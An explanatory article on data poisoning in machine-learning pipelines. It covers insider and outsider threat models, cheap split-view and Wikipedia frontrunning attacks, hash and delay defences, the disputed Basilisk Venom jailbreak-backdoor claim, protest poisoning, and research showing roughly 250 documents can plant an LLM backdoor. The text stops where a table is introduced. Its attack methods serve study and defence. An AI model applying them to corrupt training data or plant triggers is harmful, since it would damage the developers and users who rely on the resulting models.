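# Insider and external threats to machine-learning data pipelines

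## Who can change training data, and with what rights

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect the examples, often millions of them, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand, so anyone who changes the examples changes how the model behaves. Researchers call this data poisoning when it is deliberate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

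A data pipeline is the series of steps by which an organisation collects, labels, cleans and stores data and feeds it into training. Some of the people who handle or contribute to that data are outsiders who post text or pictures on public websites. Others are insiders, employees and contractors with accounts on the organisation's systems. Insiders already work behind any checks on incoming data that an outsider's bad material would have to pass.

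### One photograph's way through the pipeline

Suppose a company is training a classifier to tell dogs from parrots, and one training example starts as a photograph of a dog on a hobbyist's page. Companies divide the work of handling such examples differently, but five rights matter in all of them: the rights to read, add, alter and delete records, and to approve someone else's change.

At the source, the hobbyist holds nearly all of these rights. The hobbyist can replace the picture, delete it or post more, and anyone else who opens a free account can do the same. The site's moderators can delete pictures, while the company can only read them. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how attackers at different points of a pipeline can help one another, lists eight roles: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and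 client. The hobbyist is a data owner, and a data owner who turns hostile can poison the data at the start of the pipeline.

In the collection stage that follows, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically) copies the photograph, or the company buys it from a data provider who gathers material from many owners. Once the copy enters the company's own storage, a step called ingestion, the hobbyist can still edit the original but not the copy. The crawler's account can add records in bulk. The engineers who run the crawler choose which sites it visits, so they admit or exclude whole categories of pictures without looking at any of them. Someone should approve the list of sites, though in a small team that may be the engineer who wrote it.

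A labelling worker, who may be a contractor at another firm, assigns each record a label, such as "dog" for a photograph. The worker can read the records in one queue and write one field of each, and a reviewer may overrule the label. These rights are narrow, but the label is half of each example a classifier learns from.

Cleaning scripts drop duplicates and broken files, crop pictures and remove whatever looks unsuitable. An engineer who can edit the script can alter or delete a hundred thousand photographs without opening any, and the colleague who approves the edit reads the code and may never look at the pictures. Storage administrators can usually read, add, alter and delete everything. If they also control the logs, they can erase the record of what they did.

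The training team needs only read access to the photograph, but it decides whether and how often the picture appears in training. It also picks the software and sometimes a ready-made model to start from. Duddu and colleagues point out that a hostile trainer can tamper with the training settings, a code provider can put malicious code into a library, and a model provider can supply a model that is already corrupted. The code and model providers need no access to the training data to do this. In the same scheme, the data provider prepares both the training set and the test set, so a person who can write to both can hide the damage from the evaluation.

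After release, users send the classifier new pictures and correct its mistakes, and the company may keep those corrections as training data. Duddu and colleagues place the client at the end of the pipeline and list attacks that steal or probe the model. Once the company trains on client feedback, the client is also a data owner with the right to add data. A firewall that learns its rules from live web traffic, as in *WAPP* (2026), is an extreme case because anyone who can send the website a request can add a training example. Poison in 0.5% of the traffic was enough to break the rules for one username field.

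### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of dogs and parrots to distinguish several attacks. In the most elaborate one, an attacker takes photographs of dogs, adds a yellow sticker to each, labels them "parrot" and adds them to the training set. If 100 of the 10,000 training pictures are poisoned in this way, the poison count is 100 and the poison share is 1%. The trained model still recognises ordinary dogs, but it labels a dog with a yellow sticker "parrot". This planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger.

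In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) express the same idea in symbols. The main task, *t*, maps inputs *X* to labels *Y*. The attacker adds pairs (*x*ᵇ, *y*ᵇ) to the training set to teach the model a second task, *t*ᵇ, which maps inputs with the trigger, *X*ᵇ, to labels the attacker chooses, *Y*ᵇ. A model trained on the mixture learns both tasks and generalises both, so the backdoor works on stickered dogs that were never in the training data. Accuracy on clean test pictures hardly changes, so an ordinary quality check can miss the backdoor. Only someone who knows about the sticker can measure the attack success rate, which is the fraction of stickered test dogs that the model calls parrots.

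Cruder poisoning attacks don't need a trigger. An attacker who swaps the labels on enough images of dogs and parrots makes the model less accurate for all users, while a targeted attack makes it misclassify one chosen photograph without affecting how it classifies others.

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. This definition omits deletion, although removing every picture of a rare breed also changes what the model learns. The omission matters little in research on outsiders, who can seldom delete anything beyond their own posts, but it matters more for cleaning engineers and storage administrators, who delete data as part of their jobs.

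### Goal, knowledge, capability and access

A threat model specifies who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Without one, a claim that a pipeline is "secure against poisoning" has no definite meaning, because a filter that stops a hobbyist may not stop an administrator.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three kinds of violation by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability makes the model useless to its users, as with the swapped labels. An attack on integrity, such as a backdoor, produces particular wrong answers that the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. Poisoning can also make a later privacy attack easier. Duddu and colleagues gathered 28 papers in which poisoning during training helps some later attack, including attacks that reveal whose records the training set contained.

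An attacker's capability is what they control. The NIST taxonomy lists six capabilities, most of which correspond to a stage in the photograph's journey. Anyone who can insert or modify records, from the hobbyist to the storage administrator, has training data control. Library maintainers and engineers with the right to edit the training code have source code control, trainers and model providers have model control, and every user has query access. Testing data control means altering the inputs the model receives after release. The remaining entry, label limit, is a restriction on attackers who can supply a picture but cannot control its label, and who must therefore craft poison that still looks right under a correct label. This limit applies to the hobbyist but not to the labelling contractor.

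According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. Someone has to put a trigger, such as a sticker, into the training set, and that person or someone else has to show it to the model once it is in use. A labeller who plants a backdoor in a system that takes input only from a factory's cameras may be unable to set it off without a partner on the factory floor.

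The six capabilities describe what an attacker controls but not how the attacker gained that control. A stranger who posts a thousand images of stickered dogs and an administrator who writes a thousand into storage both have training data control. They differ in access, meaning the account, role or public interface through which they act. Access determines which checks the poisoned data must pass and whose name appears in the log. Duddu and colleagues do include the attacker's role explicitly, as one of seven parts of the threat model. The others are the attacker's objective, willingness to depart from the prescribed procedure, use of feedback from the model to refine the attack, number of queries, knowledge of the model, and knowledge of the data.

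The NIST scheme places attacks on a range according to the attacker's knowledge. At one end, white-box attackers know the training data and the model's architecture and settings. At the other, black-box attackers know little or nothing and use only the interfaces that ordinary users have. Vassilev and colleagues say that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and are useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case, and they call black-box attacks the most practical. That ranking suits outsiders, but an engineer who trains the model already has white-box knowledge.

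For cases between the two extremes, Vassilev and colleagues refer to the FAIL framework, which Suciu and colleagues introduced in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018). FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. The first three dimensions describe what the attacker knows about the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the training records. Leverage is the set of features the attacker can modify. Suciu and colleagues used these dimensions to study when an attack prepared with incomplete knowledge still works on the real system, and they showed that their targeted poisoning attack, StingRay, was practical on four classification tasks with three kinds of classifier. Eight years later, *WAPP* grades the knowledge of its simulated attackers on the same dimensions as none, partial or full.

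FAIL doesn't give a simple ranking, from weak to strong, of the people around the dog photograph. The hobbyist has complete leverage over the pixels of a few pictures but can only guess at the algorithm. A storage administrator can see and change every instance but may have no idea how the model learns. The machine-learning engineer knows the features and the algorithm thoroughly but, in a careful company, has no right to alter any records. An attack that needs both deep knowledge and broad leverage therefore requires either one person whose job unusually combines the two or two people working together.

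### Five actors

d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba (2024), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, sort threats by two questions: does the person have approved access, and does the person intend harm? Their answers give three types. An outsider has no approved access and intends harm. A malicious insider has approved access and intends to abuse it. A careless insider has approved access and no ill will, but uses or leaks something in a way the organisation did not intend.

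Data pipelines require two more categories. The first is the unwitting contributor, an honest person or an automated tool that passes on data that somebody else has poisoned or that is unfit for some other reason. A labeller who correctly follows the instructions on a picture with an invisible trigger has made no mistake, so better training for labellers would not have helped. The careless insider, by contrast, did do something wrong, such as leaving a storage folder open to the public. The second addition is the compromised account, where an outsider has obtained an insider's credentials. In this case the two questions concern different people, because the outsider is using the insider's access for their own purposes.

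Official definitions of insider threat are broad enough to cover most of the people who can change training data. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an insider as any person who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources", and insider threat as the danger that such a person will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, likewise describe access used "either maliciously or unintentionally". Everyday usage is narrower. SANS, a security-training organisation, says most people take the term to mean a trusted individual who causes harm on purpose.

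The phrase "has or had" in the official wording includes former employees, whose accounts may remain active after their contracts end. CISA counts contractors and vendors with some level of access as third-party threats, which includes the labelling firm. It divides unintentional threats into negligence, where the insider knows the policy and ignores it, and accident, where the insider makes a mistake. The careless insider can be either. CISA's category for collusion between an insider and an outside party fits a backdoor that one person plants and another triggers.

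Duddu and colleagues give a detailed threat model, but it does not cover people who depart from procedure by mistake. Their attackers are either "honest-but-curious", following the procedure but misusing what they see, or "malicious", departing from it at will.

Estimates of how common insider incidents are depend heavily on who counts as an insider. D'Aliberti and colleagues cite an estimate that insiders account for 55% of cybersecurity incidents, with 43% of those inadvertent. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2017 US survey in which respondents attributed 20% of electronic crime events to known or suspected insiders. The gap is probably due in part to honest mistakes, which are rarely crimes. Neither figure isolates tampering with training data, so a company can't use them to decide whether to worry more about its crawler or its staff.

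The definitions also refer to people, but software writes much of the data in a pipeline, through tools such as crawlers, cleaning scripts and models that label data for other models. CISA revised its insider-threat guide on 9 September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive but does not assess its role in insider incidents more broadly. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, argues in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that machine accounts and AI agents should now count as insiders. This seems right for data pipelines, because a cleaning script with write access to the whole store has more power over the model than most employees do.

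Booth adds that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. A log entry records the account, time and action but not the motive, and if the account was compromised, it identifies the wrong person.

| Actor | Can see | Can change | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Public sources; the model's answers | Own posts, uploads and feedback | Little in practice, if a throwaway account is the only trace |
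| Malicious insider | Whatever the job opens | Whatever the account can write, perhaps logs too | The act itself, under contract and criminal law, if the log survives |
| Careless insider | Whatever the job opens | The same, including settings that let others in | The mistake, under company policy |
| Unwitting contributor | The records in hand, without recognising the fault in them | The records they add or pass on | Very little, having followed the procedure |
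| Outsider using a compromised account | Whatever the account's owner can see | Whatever the account's owner can change | Nothing at first, because the log names the owner |

### The attacker in the research literature

Most poisoning experiments concern the first row of that table. Cinà and colleagues describe three scenarios from the literature, none of which involves an attacker on the victim's own staff. In two of them, the victim gathers data from external, possibly corrupt sources and either trains a model from scratch or adapts an existing one. In the third, the victim outsources training to a firm that may cheat.

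Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explicitly assume that the attacker controls part of the training data and that training takes place in a trusted environment. They call attacks on the supply chain or the training infrastructure "out of our scope". They give sensible reasons. Large datasets come from many users of social media or crowdsourcing sites, those sites have moderators, and a collector can cap how much it takes from each user. To control more records, the attacker must open more accounts and keep them active, so the effort an attack requires is roughly proportional to the number of records it needs.

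The researchers measure a training set-up by its resistance point, the lowest share of poisoned data at which the model's accuracy on the backdoor task rises sharply. They then search for training settings that raise this point. In their tests, the search raised resistance three- to fivefold, with a minor loss of accuracy on the main task. This helps against outsiders, because someone who needed a thousand images of stickered dogs would now need three to five thousand, and correspondingly more accounts to submit them.

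For an insider with write access, effort does not grow in proportion to the number of records altered. An administrator can alter five thousand records as easily as one thousand by changing one number in a script. Caps on each contributor do not apply, and moderators on the image site do not see the records, because they never pass through the upload page. The insider may also be able to change the test set or the training settings that the defence has tuned. A higher resistance point still has some value, since a larger alteration gives an auditor more to find, but it no longer measures the attacker's effort.

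The usual remedy is access control. Cinà and colleagues recommend that only authorised and trusted users be able to modify and validate training data, which keeps outsiders out but leaves open how to guard against the trusted users. d'Aliberti and colleagues remark that organisations mostly rely on policy for this, and that few technical methods prevent a malicious insider from putting poisoned data into a curated dataset. Gardner and colleagues include separation of duties and least privilege in their 22 practices for managing insider risk. Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its task needs, so that the labelling contractor can write labels but cannot change the pictures. Two-person approval means that no one can make a given change alone, so a malicious insider must find an accomplice or deceive a colleague, and someone who has stolen one account must steal a second.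 Provenance is a record of where data came from and who changed it. It lets an investigator trace a stickered dog back past the honest labeller to the page or account that supplied it.

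## Outsiders who edit or buy the sources of public datasets

Controls such as two-person approval take effect once data is in an organisation's own storage, but an outsider acts before then. Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker already controls some training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate that an outsider with little money could get chosen content into datasets that people train on. Their attacker is fairly unskilled and knows only what the datasets' publishers make public.

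### Buying an expired domain

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from publishing the images themselves. LAION-5B, one of the largest, lists five billion address-caption pairs, and the images total several hundred terabytes. To train on such a dataset, a user runs a program that downloads each image from its original website.

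The pictures can change after the maintainer compiles the index and before somebody downloads them. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this gap split-view poisoning. Suppose that a kennel club's website hosts 500 photographs of dogs and that a maintainer adds their addresses and captions to an index. Some years later the club lets its domain name lapse. An attacker who has read the public index buys the name and serves different pictures at those 500 addresses. The index hasn't changed, but everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the attacker's pictures under the club's captions. The attacker needn't know when the downloads will happen, because they control the domain for as long as they pay the fees. People who downloaded the dataset earlier are unaffected.

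To find out how much of each dataset was for sale, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets four times, from two data centres in both May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar also listed it for sale. They left out names held by speculators, which tend to be expensive and slow to buy. They ranked the domains by images hosted per dollar and added them up in that order until the attacker's budget ran out. The table gives some of the results, including what an attacker could control for $1,000.

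| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

For $60, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which for COYO-700M is about 75,000 images. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with five other agencies, gives the cost of effective poisoning as roughly $1,000 in many instances, and as little as $60 for a dataset such as COYO-700M.

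Older datasets generally contain more dead domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have bought the domains for 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, so some of the earliest domains had lapsed by then.

An attack on an old index would achieve little if nobody still downloaded it, so the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled, contacted all six domains, and sent at least half of its requests to images from that dataset. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The count is probably low, since it misses anyone who spread a download over several addresses.

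A buyer of domains can't change the captions, which are in the maintainer's index, but the researchers found a way round this limit, which the NIST taxonomy describes as limited control over labels. To make a model label an unrelated picture "apple", they searched the LAION-400M index for 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose images were on domains that could be bought. They then replaced those images with the unrelated picture in a local copy of the dataset, and did the same for nine other labels. For a second attack, they chose ten harmless pictures and paired each with 1,000 captions that the index marked as unsafe, so that an image filter would block it. They trained one model on the result. The first attack worked on 60% of its targets and the second on 90%, with a poison share of 0.00025% for each target. These percentages are rough because each attack had only ten targets,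 but they establish that an attacker who controls only the pictures can succeed with a very small share of the data.

Nobody outside the laboratory received a poisoned image, because the researchers' servers answered every image request with an error message, which causes download programs to skip the image. Each domain's front page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody asked for one back.

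The researchers also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs of earlier attacks, looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. Co-author Florian Tramèr told IEEE Spectrum that there may not have been a big enough incentive for such attacks yet. He expected advertising to provide one, for instance if a company could make a search engine's model rate its brand above a rival's.

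### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Attackers need a different method for Wikipedia, because nobody can buy an article and volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and instead publishes complete snapshots, which people use to train models. Snapshots of the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. A false edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning poisoning.

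The attacker has to know when the program will reach a given article. The English snapshot takes nearly a day, and several copies of the program work through the articles in order of their identification numbers, at much the same speed each time. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the start time. If *t*₀ is the start of the new snapshot, *s*₀ the start of the previous one, and *s*ᵢ the time at which the previous one reached article *i*, then the new snapshot will reach that article at about

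*t*ᵢ ≈ *t*₀ + (*s*ᵢ − *s*₀)

If the last snapshot reached an article seven hours after starting, the next one should too. Wikimedia doesn't publish these times, but the researchers could estimate them to within 27 minutes on average by checking which edits made it into the old snapshot and which just missed it. Most of their forecasts for the next snapshot were accurate to within half an hour.

The researchers then measured how long false edits last. In 18 months of English Wikipedia's edit history, they identified reversals by their edit comments and found that about 32% came more than an hour after the edit they undid. An attacker's edit can fail because it was made too early and reversed before the snapshot, or because it was made too late to be included. For each possible lead time, the researchers calculated the fraction of edits that would avoid both failures, which was 6.5% at the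 best lead time.

The 6.5% figure, the best-known number in the paper, is the average success rate across all articles for an attacker who makes one well-timed edit to each. To poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, an attacker would therefore have to vandalise every article in a single day. The researchers say that editing limits and bans would probably prevent this. The NSA and its partners omit that caveat when they report that malicious actors could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia".

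The 6.5% figure, however, understates the chance of success for an attacker who targets only a few articles. The calculation counts an edit as a failure whenever the timing is in doubt, and it allows only one attempt per article, whereas a real attacker could try again after each reversal. Smaller editions of Wikipedia are often easier targets because their snapshots run more predictably. Of 35 other languages examined, 22 had a higher rate than English, and the highest rate was 25.3%.

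All of this is an estimate from public records. The researchers made no edits because they thought it unethical to vandalise an encyclopedia to measure how quickly the damage was repaired, so nobody has tested the attack from start to finish. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

### Hashes, delays and agreement between sites

The obvious remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different code. The maintainer computes a hash of each picture while compiling the index and publishes it next to the picture's address. The download program recomputes the hash and discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes. The researchers also wrote a hash-checking option for img2dataset, the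 program used for about three-quarters of the downloads they had seen.

Checking images against their original hashes stops the attack completely, but it also rejects many harmless images. Websites routinely resize, crop and re-encode their pictures, and any of these changes breaks the match. The researchers measured the effect using the original CC-3M images, which they still had from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million. The search for earlier attacks had found no malicious replacement in CC-3M, so practically all of those rejections would be false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 62%. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

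This drawback helps to explain why people leave the protection off. LAION-400M comes with hashes, but checking them is optional. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older collections of faces, already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers replied that this was true of every large dataset of the past decade, and that three more had come out without hashes since they first posted their findings.

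A matching hash also shows only that a picture is the one the maintainer saw. If an attacker bought the domain before the maintainer first visited it, the hash will match the poisoned picture. The defence assumes a trustworthy index, and the researchers name insider risk as one way that assumption could fail. A maintainer's employee who can edit the index can replace an address and its hash together, and every download program will then accept the new picture as genuine.

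For Wikipedia, the researchers propose taking articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when the snapshot will reach each one. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If the snapshot is spread at random over 24 hours, a false edit that lasts that long has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being captured, and the researchers estimate that 89.5% of articles would be protected. The remaining 10.5% isn't directly comparable to the original 6.5%, which is a deliberately low estimate of the attacker's success. Random order is weaker against someone with many accounts who restores the false text each time a volunteer removes it.

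Delayed release is more effective. Wikipedia would take the snapshot, hold it for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. It would exclude other editors' changes, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete accurate text. The researchers estimate that extending review from five minutes to a day raises the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as much vandalism survives. The snapshot would be a day older, which hardly matters for training. Neither remedy helps much with articles that few people read, or with edits that look correct to a human reviewer but were written to influence a model.

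An ordinary web crawl has none of these protections. Common Crawl, the best-known public one, copies pages from all over the web without anyone examining them. Checking a hash requires an earlier, trusted copy, and the crawled copy is often the first that anyone has kept. A second visit can't show whether a large change is tampering, since an honest news site may replace its whole front page within an hour. A crawl also has no moderators whose corrections a collector could wait for.

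The remaining defence is for developers to accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. The NSA and its partners recommend this approach, and they advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data not to use it for now. Nobody has measured how well the approach works at the scale of a web crawl. It would discard anything that only one site publishes, including much of the specialised material that makes a crawl useful, and it would accept a false story that a hundred sites had copied.

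### Basilisk Venom

In early 2025, an outsider was reported to have done all this to a commercial model. The security researcher Pliny the Liberator keeps a public GitHub repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) for more than 25 models. Late that January, Pliny found that a short prompt mentioning this work and asking the model to free itself was enough to jailbreak R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository and thereby built in a backdoor, and named the case Basilisk Venom. In July 2024, participants in an online discussion had predicted that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models, and the paper treats R1 as the fulfilment of that prediction.

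The evidence is that the prompt worked. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator didn't examine any training data, and the "confirmation" in their account is a post by Figueroa himself. They say the prompt needed no live internet connection, but they describe no test of this. They also don't report trying the prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's, the simplest way to find out whether the name acted as a trigger.

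There are at least two other explanations. One is that the model may have looked the repository up. The Stack reported a nearly identical trick on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, and Pliny said that one worked because the model's search tool had fetched text he had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classed the Qwen case as indirect prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions it finds in a document while answering. That requires no change to the training data, although Simonovich added that it could turn into data poisoning if a model were trained on the same repositories.

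R1 may also have been so easy to jailbreak that no backdoor was necessary. In the same weeks, according to Fortune (2025), researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them. NIST tested a later version, R1-0528, with a common jailbreaking technique and found that it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models it tested. When nearly every jailbreak works on a model, the success of another is very weak evidence about how the model was trained.

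It is still quite possible that the repository was in the training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, describes a base model trained on web pages and e-books with a large amount of code-related content. The paper also acknowledges that the crawled pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek had not set out to collect. Outsiders can't settle the question. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, DeepSeek doesn't state when its training data ends, and only open training data would allow a direct audit. Even proof that the repository was included would not show that it caused the behaviour.

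Later writers have dropped these doubts. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in the policy report *AI Integrity* that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", citing only the original post. A blog post by the security company Lakera adds that the prompts were hidden in code comments, a detail that Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator do not report. Basilisk Venom is best treated as an unproven claim about a plausible attack, not as the first confirmed poisoning of a commercial model.

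### Poisoning as protest

Since January 2026, some outsiders have openly set out to poison training data in protest against AI companies. The Poison Fountain project asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to pages of bad material. According to Red Hot Cyber, these pages probably contain code with logic errors that are hard to spot. The project was inspired by research Anthropic published in October 2025, which found that a small number of malicious documents can affect a model of any size tested. However, the behaviour in that research appeared only in response to a trigger. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse for everyone, which may well take far more material.

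Futurism reported that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber said there are five members and only some of them do. Both outlets relied on an article in The Register, a technology news site, which cited an unnamed source. All the coverage therefore comes from one anonymous person who speaks for the project and gains attention by making the claim. Nobody has independently confirmed it.

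If the claim is true, these people are still outsiders for the purpose of this attack, because they publish pages on the open web and wait for crawlers, as anyone could, and don't use their accounts at work. But an engineer who knows which pages an employer's filters reject could use that inside knowledge to write pages that get through. Reviewing what staff do on company systems would not reveal this.

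The wider movement is less technical. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group on data poisoning that has gained 46,000 followers since January. Its main example of success is an AI search summary on DuckDuckGo that said Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on freshly retrieved pages, so the episode shows that false posts can affect a search tool's output, but not whether any model has learned from them. Many artists have a narrower aim and use tools such as Nightshade, which makes pictures harder for a model to learn from through changes that people barely notice.

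TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that the movement may harm the wrong targets. The large AI companies filter and review their data, but the protesters can't choose who downloads their pages, and hospitals and banks often use models with narrower datasets and fewer checks.

### What the outsider risks and controls

An outsider can start by buying a few lapsed domain names, or by editing Wikipedia for free, and usually risks little. Buying a lapsed domain is an ordinary purchase, and the usual penalty for vandalising Wikipedia is a ban. However, an article from The Conversation, reposted by SoylentNews in 2026 as *Is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, notes that people who poison data may face criminal penalties under US or UK computer-misuse law. Prosecutors would first have to connect a web page to a harmed model, and then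 to a person. Any AI company employees behind Poison Fountain face a greater risk, since their employers could dismiss them without a prosecution.

Outsiders cannot control what happens to the data after it leaves the public web. In the LAION-400M experiment, the poison was one picture repeated behind 1,000 captions, and routine removal of duplicate images would have deleted nearly all of it. An attacker could vary the copies slightly, but would have to guess how different they must be for the company's software to keep them. Many developers also train on only part of a larger index, such as the most attractive pictures, and the attacker cannot control which part. An insider with access to the storage can check whether the poisoned records are still there, while an outsider has to wait months for the finished model and then query it. That is the same kind of test that left the Basilisk Venom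 claim unproven.

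## How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Outside attackers can't see which of their pages survive filtering, but they want to know how many must survive for a backdoor to work. Until late 2025, most researchers expressed this number as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data used for pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns from a very large amount of general text. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), three of the four behaviours they planted survived the later training that turns such a model into an assistant, and the simplest survived at 0.001%. A fixed percentage would reassure developers of large models, because larger models train on more text and so would require more poison. For a dataset of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

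*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) showed that, for the backdoors tested, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and their work inspired the Poison Fountain protest.

### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

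Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write nonsense after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behavior partly because they could measure it during pre-training. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only after later training has taught the model to refuse them.

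The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

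To test whether an attack worked, the researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to guess as a pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

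The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor also took hold after training on a similar number of poisoned documents at each size. The researchers tried only three counts, so the minimum for this backdoor is known only to lie between 100 and 250.

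In another experiment, which used less compute, the researchers tested a different behaviour. They resumed the pre-training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison shares from 0.1% to 5%, models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of records a model processes before each adjustment. The researchers suspect that the number of separate adjustments matters, in which case poison would work better if spread thinly through the data.

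### Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a kind of post-training that uses a much smaller, curated dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

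For the GPT-3.5-turbo results, the researchers fitted a formula in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the poison count:

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and as the exponent nears zero, the success rate nears 100% whatever the value of *n*. By this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when there are 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, which is why the title has "near-constant" rather than "constant". The researchers warn that other formulas might fit their data as well.

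The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs depends on how the developer trains the model. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, it fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate (how strongly each example changes the model) to 16 times its lowest setting. The order of the training data also mattered. Poisoned examples placed at the start of Llama's fine-tuning had lost most of their effect by the end, and mixing them evenly through the data worked best.

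### What a fixed count means for a small attacker

The table compares the two rules for datasets of three sizes, taking 0.1% as the fixed share.

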